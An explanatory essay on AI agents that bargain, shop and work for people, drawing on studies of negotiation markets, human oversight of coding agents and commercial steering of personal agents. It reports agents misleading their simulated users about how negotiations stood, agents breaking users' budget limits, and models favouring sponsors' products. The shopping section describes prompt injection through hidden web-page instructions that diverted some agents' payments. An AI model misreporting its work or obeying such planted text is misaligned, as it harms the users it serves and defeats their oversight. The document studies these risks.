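If both sides upgrade to Opus, the price hardly changes. People lose money when their agent is worse than the other side's, and any gain one person makes on the price by upgrading is a loss for the other. This is close to what Acemoglu feared from hard-nosed agents. Stronger agents might also find trades that weaker ones miss, which would benefit both sides. The price estimates come only from completed deals, and Anthropic warns that they may be too high if Opus agents were better at picking opportunities.

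Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked what they bought and sold through Opus higher, and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. If people were equally likely to prefer either, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

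People may still be able to tell a good agent from a bad one. A sample of 28 could easily miss a real preference, and people were ranking whole bundles of goods, so someone might reasonably prefer an overpriced book they wanted to a cheap one they didn't. But the survey showed participants their results from all four markets, an advantage ordinary users won't have. Someone who sells a broken bike for $38 in an ordinary market can't find out that a better agent would have got $65, even from a complete log of the negotiation.

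### Telling an agent how to bargain

Some participants asked their agents to be nice because they were dealing with colleagues. One told his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". These instructions made no statistically significant difference to whether items sold or to the prices people paid. Sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1, which could easily be chance.

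The agents followed their instructions. An employee named Rowan asked for the style of an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and his agent kept up the role through one negotiation after another, weeping and tipping its dusty hat. Participants could also decide what to sell and the lowest price they would take, so they had real power over the agent's goal as well as its manner. How well the agent pursued that goal depended much more on its model, which participants could not choose.

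Another experiment suggests the opposite. In *Agentic Interactions*, Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra had people write instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf. The results varied at least as much as when people negotiated with each other. Who wrote an agent's instructions affected the results as much as the information and code the agents shared, and often more. The abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), calls the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and suggests it could become a new source of inequality.

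The two findings may be compatible. Participants in the study by Imas and his co-authors wrote their own instructions, while in Project Deal Claude interviewed everyone and Anthropic prepared the instructions from the answers. A good interview could make up for a user's lack of skill at writing prompts, though nobody has tested this. If it does, it would narrow the second-level digital divide and leave the quality of the model as the main difference.

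Project Deal's participants were also unusual. They were volunteers who worked for the company that makes Claude, and they were trading ping-pong balls and old bikes with colleagues they would see the next day. Businesses out for profit might take much more from a weak agent and try to trick it into revealing its owner's limits.

Simulations of consumer markets support at least the main result. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that users of less capable agents lost significant sums to stronger ones. Some agents in that study also broke their users' budget limits or failed to reach deals that would have suited both sides, according to the summary in *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025). In the economic model, a cap on the adviser's choices protected the investor, but only because the adviser had to respect it. To get that protection, a user would need to set the limit on the bank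 card, not just in the agent's instructions.

### A second market, with books

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and then sent an agent to trade for something they would enjoy. Each person also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well the agent knew their taste.

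Ten books make 45 possible pairs. The agents put 61% of the pairs, or about 27, in the same order as their owners did. Guessing would get 22 or 23 right. This may be surprisingly good for such a short conversation, as Anthropic says, but an agent like this is still wrong about which of two books its owner would prefer nearly four times in ten.

The agents traded well once trading began. The market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. Anthropic also reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did.

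An AI agent that negotiates well but misunderstands what its owner wants will get a good price on the wrong book. Shahidi and Rusak, writing with other economists, expect AI agents to make it easier to find out what people want, but Project Swap suggests that the resulting picture is rough. A user whose AI only advises her depends less on that picture, because she can look at the book before she agrees to the swap.

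### The same AI as adviser, coach and delegate

None of this shows whether Anthropic's employees would have done better with advice. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the comparison this subject needs. The study had 243 people bargain in groups of three and gave them the same AI model in three forms.

The three players traded coloured chips. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, so a trade could leave both sides better off. Players knew only their own values. On each turn, one player made an offer, such as seven red chips for three green. The other two privately accepted or declined, and if both accepted, one was chosen at random. The game ended after nine turns, and players earned a bonus based on how much they had gained.

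Every group played three games in random order, with a different form of AI help in each. The adviser recommended a move and gave its reasons, and the player could change the move before making it. With the coach, the player drafted a move first and the AI commented on it. The delegate chose and made the move, and the player could read its reasons but not veto it. All three forms ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players decided each turn whether to use the help, so a player who delegated one move could still make the next one themselves.

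| Form of help | Players who would choose it again | Used it for at least one offer | Change in group's gain, against no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | 72% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | 15% | 62% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | 19% | 65% | +8.4 points |

The last column is in percentage points of the largest gain a group could have made. In an earlier experiment with the same game, groups without AI achieved about 54% of that maximum. Access to the delegate raised this to about 62%.

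Only the gain from the delegate is distinguishable from chance, and only narrowly. A difference this large would occur about 3% of the time if the delegate had no effect, or 10% after correcting for testing three forms of help. The gain for individual players was weaker. The main tests also compare each form of help with the earlier players, not with the other two forms, so they don't directly show that the delegate helped more than the adviser.

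The preference for the adviser is much clearer. Many who chose it liked staying in charge ("I still have full control", one wrote), while people who chose the delegate tended to find it easier. Another 21% wanted no AI at all. Nobody had told the players how good the AI was, so they may have been guarding against an agent they had no particular reason to trust. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* studies the same choice using personal dilemmas. Its participants could consult an AI adviser, have it draft a message for them to review or let it act for them, and the experiment tests whether they favour the same adviser in each role.

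### Why groups with a delegate earned more

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". The AI proposed better trades than people did, but players did not always follow its advice. When players asked the adviser for an offer, they changed it 29% of the time, and they more often shrank the trade than enlarged it. The coach had even less influence. Fewer than a third of players revised an offer after hearing its comments, and when deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they kept their first choice 96% of the time. People in this game like small, even swaps. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), which introduced the game, found that human players made concessions out of a sense of fairness.

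The figures for individual trades don't fit this explanation very well. Accepted offers made with the AI's help created almost as much value for the two sides together in the adviser games (3.20 per trade) as in the delegate games (3.29). The gap was larger for accepted offers that people made by themselves, which created 2.68 per trade in the adviser games and 3.11 in the delegate games. The delegate games also had more of these unaided trades. When the averages are multiplied by the number of trades, unaided offers account for about nine-tenths of the delegate games' lead over the adviser games. People can't have spoiled the AI's suggestions in those trades, because they hadn't asked for any.

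Zhu and colleagues think the delegates' good offers improved the whole market, including for people who didn't use delegates. Players who never delegated an offer earned 22% more in these games than players in the earlier games without AI, and slightly more than the players who did delegate. If so, the delegates helped their users' opponents, which is the opposite of what Acemoglu expects.

But the improvement for these players could be chance, and they had chosen to play without help. The best bargainers may have been happy to take an AI's advice but unwilling to let it make their moves. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and it looks fairly likely from their data. The adviser games had just as many good AI-assisted trades, yet players who didn't use the adviser gained nothing from them.

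Time pressure may also have mattered. The AI took more than ten seconds of a 60-second turn to respond. Players using the adviser had that much less time to think, while the delegate moved for them. Players also couldn't tell which offers came from an AI, and they might have been more suspicious if they could.

So the most direct test available weakly favours delegation on earnings, but it provides little evidence about control. The game was too short for anyone to lose a skill or become dependent, or for fairness to bring later benefits. Among colleagues who will bargain again next month, an even swap that wastes a little value may be worth making because it builds trust, as Zhu and colleagues point out.

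They suggest a compromise in which the agent's move goes ahead after a short delay unless the user vetoes it. But a user who feels obliged to check every move would lose much of the benefit.

### An agent that checks with its user

In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested how agents bargain when they have to keep their users involved. They ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models. In one version, the agent got a written description of what its user wanted and bargained alone. In the other, it had to ask the user what they wanted, could consult them again during the talks, and needed their consent to any deal. Another AI model played the user, so the results concern the agents' behaviour, not how real people would respond.

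The side with an involved user earned 13.7% more on average. The gain disappeared when the user answered every question with a phrase like "I'll leave it to you". Users who gave proper guidance at the start and then became passive got about half the gain.

This seems to contradict the chip game, where adding human judgment to the AI's didn't help, but the type of game may explain the difference. The largest gains came from haggling over a price and splitting $100, where more for one side means less for the other. An involved user made no significant difference in two games closer to chip trading, where the sides divided several kinds of goods that they valued differently. Users may help an agent claim a bigger share but not find a trade that suits everyone.

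Involving the user had a drawback, because in 14.3% of games the agent misled its user, usually by misreporting how the talks were going. One agent pushed its user to accept a deal by claiming that the seller wouldn't lower the price, which the seller had never said. Feng and colleagues had asked whether an agent could talk a disengaged user into approving things. Here, simulated users sometimes approved deals based on false reports. But the false reports didn't raise the agents' payouts, and Pan and colleagues regard them as failures rather than a tactic.

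GPT-5.6 Terra misled its user in 1.6% of games, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in half. Haiku was also the weaker model in Project Deal. Someone with a poor agent may therefore get a worse price and a less reliable account of how the agent reached it, so a right to approve the deal is worth much less to them than to someone with a better agent.

### Equal budgets and other remedies

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, suggests making agent markets fairer by giving each user's agent an equal starting sum of virtual currency. Agents could use it to bid for shared resources, such as specialised tools or priority when computers are busy. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined shipwrecked people dividing up an island by auction. Everyone gets the same number of clamshells to bid with, and the auction ends when nobody would prefer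 someone else's bundle.

This would stop rich users from outbidding poor ones. The researchers also expect equal budgets to give agents equal negotiating power, but Project Deal casts doubt on that. Every agent in it had $100, and people whose agents ran on Haiku still made fewer deals at worse prices. Agents could perhaps buy better tools with their currency, but a user who started with a weak agent would then have less left to spend on everything else.

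An equal budget also buys less for someone whose agent doesn't know what they want. The proposal relies on bids that reflect how strongly each user wants something, but the agents in Project Swap often got wrong even which of two books their user preferred. People who explain themselves well, or who let an agent read years of their email, would get more out of the same budget. Dworkin knew that equal clamshells wouldn't make up for unequal talents, so he added a scheme modelled on insurance to compensate people who had less talent. Compensating people for bad agents would be harder, since they may not know their agent is bad.

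*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions two other remedies but presents neither as an easy solution. The first is a basic agent service for everybody. This would help people who have no agent, but the table of prices suggests they would still be at a disadvantage against anyone with a better one.

The second is a credential system that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability. That could work for two neighbours trading a bike, but Sally, whose insurer refused to pay for her ultrasound, can't take her claim to another insurer whose agent is as weak as hers.

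Equal budgets would also not settle who makes the rules. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, thinks the most likely outcome is a handful of platforms that each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. Someone who lost out through the dealings of many agents might then find that no one has the authority to correct it. In Project Deal, Anthropic chose the models, wrote the agents' instructions and decided which market would count. Doubling every participant's $100 budget would not have given them more say in these decisions.

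## Supervising more agents than one person can check

The Anthropic employees who took part in Project Deal each had one agent, which traded ping-pong balls and old bikes. At work they may run many agents at once, and they get new models early, so they should have plenty of control if full access to automation provides it. Studies of these employees, and of other people who use Anthropic's coding agent, suggest that users still decide what the agents should achieve but can check only a small part of the work. The studies also suggest that people who don't know the task well are worse at rescuing it when it goes wrong.

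### Six agent hours for every human hour

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) draws on the company's employment records, usage logs, calendars and staff surveys. Many of its figures come from computer logs or an AI classifier, so what they mean depends on how the terms are defined. A Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), gives the definitions.

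| Finding | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|
| By August 2026, agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked | Running time of sessions that employees started, counting each parallel agent and leaving out waits of more than 30 minutes, against 40 hours a week per employee |
| Non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote | Length of the agents' output, at 250 words a minute |
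| The share of sessions spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22% | An AI classifier's reading of 2,000 one-line chat summaries |
| Juniors fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires, and from 21% to 14% of technical staff | Employment records |

The six-to-one ratio is based on the hours agents worked, not on how much they achieved compared with people. If an engineer starts ten agents and each spends an hour on an approach that fails, the count still rises by ten hours. In the research departments, the ratio was 19 to 1.

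The third finding is about what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as writing instructions for agents, reviewing their plans and building dashboards to monitor them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, reports the 22% as a share of employees' time. But the figure comes from a classifier run on chats, so it can't show how much of the day this work takes up.

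The time needed to read what agents produce varies between departments. According to Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, one person's weekly agent output would take 12 hours to read in marketing, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. If a marketer and an engineer each spent ten hours a week reading, the marketer would get through five-sixths of what her agents wrote, and the engineer just over 2%.

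Nobody needs to read every line, just as a head of department doesn't need to read every email her staff send. But the engineer has to read the right 2%, and she may rely on the agents' own summaries to decide which lines those are. Like Aghion and Tirole's overloaded principal, she may approve things she would have rejected on a closer look.

Agents also compete for her attention. In Claude sessions, agents spent about 80% of the time waiting for a human. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (2026) takes its title from one employee's description of the job. An engineer quoted by Hochstein compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. Some staff have built an agent to sort the other agents' requests, or have one agent review another's work. This saves attention, but a reviewer that runs on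 the same model as the first agent may miss its mistakes.

### How far the company resembles others

Wilmers and colleagues think Anthropic could be an early sign of what will happen elsewhere. It has reorganised its work around AI more thoroughly than most companies, but it also makes the AI, and it tripled in size in a year. Anthropic has not released the raw data. Bot Mutiny reports that outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, with the company expected to go public soon.

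The researchers tried to separate the effect of agents from the company's growth. They compared 192 engineers who had taken up agents with 74 who hadn't, and found that the adopters added much more code after they started using them. But engineers choose when to adopt a new tool, so those about to take on a big project may have started sooner.

Producing more code helps little if nobody checks it properly, so Wilmers and colleagues compared agent-written code with code the same person wrote by hand, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. People deleted or reversed the two kinds at similar rates. This is encouraging, but people have to notice a fault before they remove the code. If they read agents' code less carefully than their own, more of its faults could go unnoticed and so be missing from the comparison.

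### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people use automatic approval more often as they get used to Claude Code. By default, users must approve every action, much like the approver on Feng and colleagues' scale, but they can turn on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

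Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring. A beginner who checks each step in advance rarely has to interrupt, while an experienced user lets Claude work and steps in when something looks wrong.

Oversight seems to be moving from single steps to plans and exceptions, which may improve it. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* acknowledges that people sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval. Plan Mode in Claude Code is meant to address this by having Claude present its whole plan, which the user can edit, before starting. Reading one plan carefully probably gives a person more control than clicking yes to forty actions.

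People do seem to make most of the planning decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a classifier to list the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and judge who made each one. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

The same evidence also gives reasons to think oversight is declining. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in only 32% of interruptions. In another 17%, they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they already had enough help. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct Claude in only about 3% of turns.

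Human involvement was also lower on harder work. In software that businesses had built on Claude, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Claude stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks, which partly makes up for the lower human involvement, though it may not stop at the right moments.

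Each reading is right about a different part of the work. Suppose an engineer approves a plan to add a login page, and the agent builds a page that works but stores the passwords unprotected. She still controls the goal, but the plan contained no mistake for her to catch, and nothing on the screen would make her interrupt. Reviewing plans and exceptions lets people control what an agent is trying to do and stop it when it visibly goes wrong, but somebody has to check the details to catch a fault like this one.

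Many such faults can still be corrected if someone finds them in time. Anthropic judged that only 0.8% of the actions it sampled were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But it looked at each action separately and couldn't follow what happened next.

### What expertise adds

Some users are much better than others at finding problems. In the study of 400,000 sessions, the classifier also rated each user's understanding of the task on five levels, from novice to expert. "Trouble" below means clear signs of failure, such as an error or repeated attempts at the same thing.

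| | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Success with firm evidence, such as passing tests | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up after trouble without writing any code | 19% | 5–7% |

Knowing the subject mattered more than being a programmer. Anthropic's example is an accountant who has never used Python but tells Claude exactly which rules a script must follow, then spots the case the script gets wrong when closing the month's books. The classifier would count this accountant as an expert. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs met the strictest standard of success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

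Experts also delegate more work with each instruction. A typical expert instruction led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. An expert who knows what the result should look like can describe it and recognise it, so she has less need to watch every step.

The gaps in the table may be too large, because the classifier rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts. It rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make a competent person look like a novice. Anthropic compared sessions of similar value on the same kind of task, which reduces the effect of other differences between users but doesn't remove this bias.

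### The out-of-the-loop problem

Pilots and control-room operators faced a similar difficulty decades ago. A person who only watches an automated system can lose track of what it is doing, and may be slow and out of practice when she has to take over after a failure. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. More automation improved performance when the automation worked, and tended to reduce the operator's workload. But operators with more automation understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed. These harms were most likely when the automation helped select actions rather than only analysing information. A tool that only gives advice can do this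 too, because recommending an option is part of choosing one.

The trade-off may not hold everywhere. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, 2020) tested licensed nuclear operators in a realistic simulator and did not find it. These operators train regularly for breakdowns, which may keep them ready to take over. Most people who use AI agents have no equivalent training.

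*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, reports a similar loss of understanding among software engineers given an AI coding assistant. In the experiment, 52 engineers, most of them junior, worked on tasks that used an unfamiliar Python library, some with the assistant and others without it. In a quiz soon afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, a skill they would need to check an agent's work.

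Engineers who had the assistant write their code tended to score lower than those who asked it to explain ideas. This is one of the few direct comparisons of delegation and advice, and it suggests that advice is better, at least for learning. But the participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

To test the out-of-the-loop problem with agents, researchers could hide a fault in software written by an agent and ask equally skilled engineers to find it. Half the engineers would have approved each of the agent's steps, and half only its plan. If the second group took much longer to find the fault, that would suggest that approving only the plan left them with a weaker understanding of the work.

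### Who decides inside a firm

In the cases so far, the user has chosen how much to delegate, but employees often can't. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that one person at Anthropic described "eternal pressure" there to move fast and "use Claude for everything". An engineer who wants to read more of her agents' code has to find the time while her colleagues are shipping theirs.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 other employers that use Claude. It distinguishes automation that managers impose from experiments that staff start. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around it.

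An employee has different kinds of control over an agent she adopts herself and one her employer installs. An accountant who tries out an agent on her own monthly reports sets its goal, knows where it is likely to make mistakes and can stop using it if it wastes her time. If the finance director installs the same agent for the whole department, the accountant still delegates work to it and may check the results, but the director decides what it is for and whether she uses it.

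Staff experiments have a limit, however. The accountant can automate her own reports, but she usually can't redesign her job or anyone else's. If the largest gains come from reorganising the workplace, managers will make most of the important decisions, even where employees found the best uses for AI.

A reorganisation can also keep people employed while changing what they do. A product design team at Anthropic used to write short pieces of text for the company's website. It began using AI for that work, then moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Cawley's *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs* (2026), an article about the interviews, describes an employer's plan to move staff "toward the tasks that AI can't yet accomplish". Workers who follow such a plan may have to move again when a new model can do their new tasks too.

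Cawley also reports that leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched. Agents give employers more to watch, because they leave a written record of what people asked for and when. The same record helps workers supervise their agents. Wilmers and colleagues could study Anthropic's staff in such detail partly because their chats, calendars and messages were available for analysis. They describe private work in unlogged meetings and direct messages as "discouraged in an AI-heavy workplace". These employees still have far more say than a courier under algorithmic management.

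The interviews are weaker evidence than the usage data. All 58 companies were Anthropic's customers, and at least 50 of them were represented by only one of the 66 interviews. An executive might describe a project as an experiment while a junior employee describes the same project as an order.

### Juniors who never learn to judge the work

Managers at Anthropic increasingly look for judgment and the ability to work independently, and put less weight on technical knowledge of a particular field. People have usually developed judgment by doing simpler work under someone who could correct them, but companies now give much of that work to agents.

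Juniors fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires. The share alone doesn't show how many fewer juniors the company hired, because technical hiring was still growing, according to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). But Anthropic would have had to triple its technical hiring to take on as many juniors as before. Around a third of its machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software managers said they were hiring less because of AI. In non-technical departments, the junior share barely changed.

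Hochstein finds this "unsurprising and depressing", since an industry that stops hiring junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones. Juniors who are hired may also learn less from their colleagues. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). Some said people now took questions to Claude first, and one noticed that juniors came to them less often.

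Some senior staff also feared losing the knowledge they needed both to write code and to criticise Claude's. More than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work, and many preferred to delegate tasks with results they could easily check. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior might suggest. Seeing the danger took experience, and someone who had only ever approved such proposals might have approved this one too.

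People can learn while using AI. The support workers Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied kept some of their improvement when outages cut off the AI's suggestions. But they had read each suggestion, decided whether to send it and seen how the customer reacted. A junior worker who hands a whole task to an agent sees only the instruction and the result.

The Claude Code data also suggest that people don't need mastery to supervise an agent reasonably well. Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, and experts did only modestly better. If that is right, juniors need enough practice to gain a working grasp of the subject, which may take much less than a decade of writing code by hand. An employer could have them solve some problems without AI, or look for faults a senior colleague has planted in an agent's work.

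It is less clear who would pay for that practice. Anthropic offers its staff shares in the company, tracks jobs at risk and moves people into new roles. Wilmers and colleagues admit that these measures don't directly address the slowdown in junior hiring, because protections for existing employees "will not benefit those not hired to begin with". A company can avoid the cost of training juniors by hiring experienced people from other companies, but only while enough other companies still train juniors.

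## Personal agents from OpenAI and Meta, and whom they serve

Anthropic's staff use agents that their employer makes and pays for, but most people will get theirs from a company that may also want to earn money from what the agent buys. Neither OpenAI nor Meta is known to accept payment to influence what its agent chooses. But experiments show that small changes to a web page can alter what a shopping agent picks, and a user who approves the purchase may never learn what the other options were.

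### What Dots and Muse do

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. Meta (2026) describes it as an agent with its own computer in the cloud that keeps working after the user closes the app. It can fill in forms, book travel and negotiate a bill. On 21 October Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

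OpenAI released its own agents, called Dots, inside ChatGPT on 29 September. It first limited them to a $100 plan, then opened them to $20 subscribers on 2 December (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

Both agents look for tasks without being asked. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. The dot checks the shop's price-match policy, then waits for approval before requesting a refund. Muse can turn a recipe someone saved on Instagram into a shopping list.

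| | Dots | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the user | $20 a month or more | Free for most uses, with paid plans |
| Asks before | Payments and bookings | Purchases and sending emails |
| Record of its work | A list of tasks and the steps in each | A log of past and planned actions |
| Memory | Shared with ChatGPT; users can't view or delete single memories | Users can tell it to forget specific things |
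| Use of data to train models | Users can turn it off | Users can opt out |

Users must transfer money and change passwords themselves rather than approve a dot's request to do so, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's help pages. Logins need only the user's approval, after which the dot stays signed in to that site until the session expires.

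Meta has a second agent, Sentinel, check each action Muse proposes. Sentinel allows the action, blocks it or asks the user. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta's executives worried that people would approve requests by reflex if they got too many, so Muse can go ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised.

In principle, users can set the goal, read what the agent did and stop it. They have less say over which model does the work. Forlini reports that OpenAI now routes some of a dot's tasks to models that use less computing power than its best one. In Project Deal, the model affected the price more than the owner's instructions did, so OpenAI's choice of model could affect how well a dot bargains.

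### What the companies know and how they earn

An agent that reads someone's email and pays their bills learns more about them than a chatbot they consult occasionally. Meta promises not to share Muse conversations with its advertising systems. But shopping through Muse could "indirectly" influence the ads people see, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent*. If Muse orders running shoes, for example, the shop may report the sale to Meta, as it would any other.

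TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* adds that Meta's policy forbids the company from looking at users' Muse data, but its technology doesn't prevent it from doing so. Meta plans a version encrypted with a key that only the user holds. This would technically prevent Meta from reading the data, but it wouldn't stop a shop from reporting a sale.

Meta's core business is advertising, and it offers Muse free to most users. OpenAI charges for Dots but expects to burn through $45 billion in cash this year, according to a report in The Information that Forlini cites. Both companies have reason to look for other income, and commission on purchases is an obvious source. When OpenAI added a checkout to ChatGPT, before it had Dots, The Decoder expected the company to take a cut of each sale (*OpenAI launches online shopping payment function for ChatGPT*).

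The Chinese technology column 智械岛 (2026), in *Personal Agent，为什么都停在付款之前？*, cites a forecast by the investment bank CICC for personal agents in China. In its base case for 2030, commissions bring in 392 billion yuan, subscriptions 84 billion and advertising 39 billion. The market barely exists yet, but the forecast suggests that sellers could end up paying agents' makers far more than users do.

The column points out a conflict in that business. Companies promote agents as a way to save money, but they earn a commission only when the user buys from a seller who pays one. When one user had Muse book a place to stay, it bypassed the booking platform and found a direct price about 60% lower. An agent that earned commission from the platform would have lost that commission by doing the same.

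### Steering a purchase without persuading the buyer

Suppose Sally's internet bill rises to $75 a month and she asks her agent to find a cheaper plan. One company in her area charges $45 and another charges $55.

If the agent's maker has a partnership with a comparison site, the agent may search for plans only there, and the $45 company may not be listed. Even if both plans appear, the $55 company may have paid for the top position. Its web page may also contain text written for software, such as a description full of words that AI models tend to favour or a hidden instruction to choose this plan and ignore the others (known as prompt injection). At the checkout, a two-year contract is selected by default, and the agent doesn't change it.

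The agent then asks Sally to approve a $55 plan that saves her $20 a month. The figures are correct, and she says yes. She will pay $120 a year more than she had to, even though she got the cheaper plan she wanted and nobody changed her mind about anything.

If a chatbot had only recommended the same plan, Sally would have had to fill in the form on the company's page herself, and she might have noticed the two-year contract or an advertisement for the $45 plan. But people often miss such things, as Yang's experiment with the investment letters showed, so advice offers only partial protection.

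A single purchase can't show whether anyone steered the agent. The $55 plan might have been faster or had better reviews. To find out, researchers have to randomly vary one feature of the page and see whether the agent's choices change with it.

### What moves a shopping agent

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Amine Allouah, Omar Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop and had agents running on several leading models buy from it. They randomly varied each product's position, price, ratings and labels.

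All the models favoured products in the top row, though they differed on which columns they preferred. They responded to price and ratings in the direction a person would, but some responded much more strongly than others. A "sponsored" tag made an agent less likely to buy a product, and an endorsement from the platform made it more likely. A marketplace could therefore promote a product more effectively by endorsing it than by honestly labelling it as an advertisement.

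Sellers could influence the agents too. The researchers had another AI make small changes to a product's description to suit the buying agents, without changing the product itself, and in some cases the product's market share rose substantially.

People also favour whatever is at the top of a page, and this experiment doesn't show that agents are easier to steer than people. But a trick that works on one agent will probably work on every other agent that runs on the same model, whereas sweets by a shop's till tempt only some customers. A seller who finds the right wording for a popular model could therefore sway the purchases of millions of buyers at once.

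*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying fast gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer. When businesses planted hidden instructions, some models sent all their payments to those businesses, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt.

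These models are now old, and their successors may shop more carefully, but prompt injection is still a problem. Xcelcor reports that OpenAI says its protections for Dots reduce the risk but "do not eliminate it". Approval before payment would let a user stop a dot that tried to buy a stranger a gift card, but it would do little for Sally, whose agent brought her a reasonable plan that wasn't the best one.

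### Advertisements in chatbots

As of 31 August 2026, ChatGPT could show ads to users on its Free and Go plans but not on Plus, Pro or its plans for organisations, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*. Dots start at Plus, so people who can afford only Free or Go get advice but no Dot, and they are also the ones who may see ads.

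Someone on ChatGPT's free plan who asks for help choosing a mattress may see a mattress ad near the answer. OpenAI chooses the ad based on the topic of the conversation, the user's rough location and the type of device. It asks permission before using more personal information. It labels the ads, keeps them separate from the answers and says they don't influence what ChatGPT recommends.

If OpenAI keeps to this, the user can see who is trying to influence her and ignore them. A commission on what an agent buys would be harder to spot, because no ad would appear. Paying $20 a month removes the ads, but the agent's purchases could still carry a commission.

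Experiments suggest that the separation between ads and answers matters a great deal. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Brian Jay Tang and colleagues had 179 people use chatbots, some of which worked personalised product promotions into their answers. Participants struggled to notice them and rated answers with unlabelled promotions more highly. Once they learned about the promotions, they found the practice manipulative and intrusive.

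In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had about 2,000 people choose an e-book from a catalogue, a fifth of which they had secretly designated as "sponsored". People picked a sponsored book 61% of the time when a chatbot promoted it, compared with 22% when they used an ordinary search page with sponsored placements. Most didn't notice the steering, and labelling the books as sponsored didn't significantly reduce it.

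The chatbots in that experiment had been instructed to promote the books. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Addison Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when a company's interest conflicts with the user's. Most models put the company first in at least some situations. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product 83% of the time, even though it cost almost twice as much as the alternative. Models' behaviour also varied with how well off the user seemed to be, so the same instructions from a sponsor could affect rich and poor users differently.

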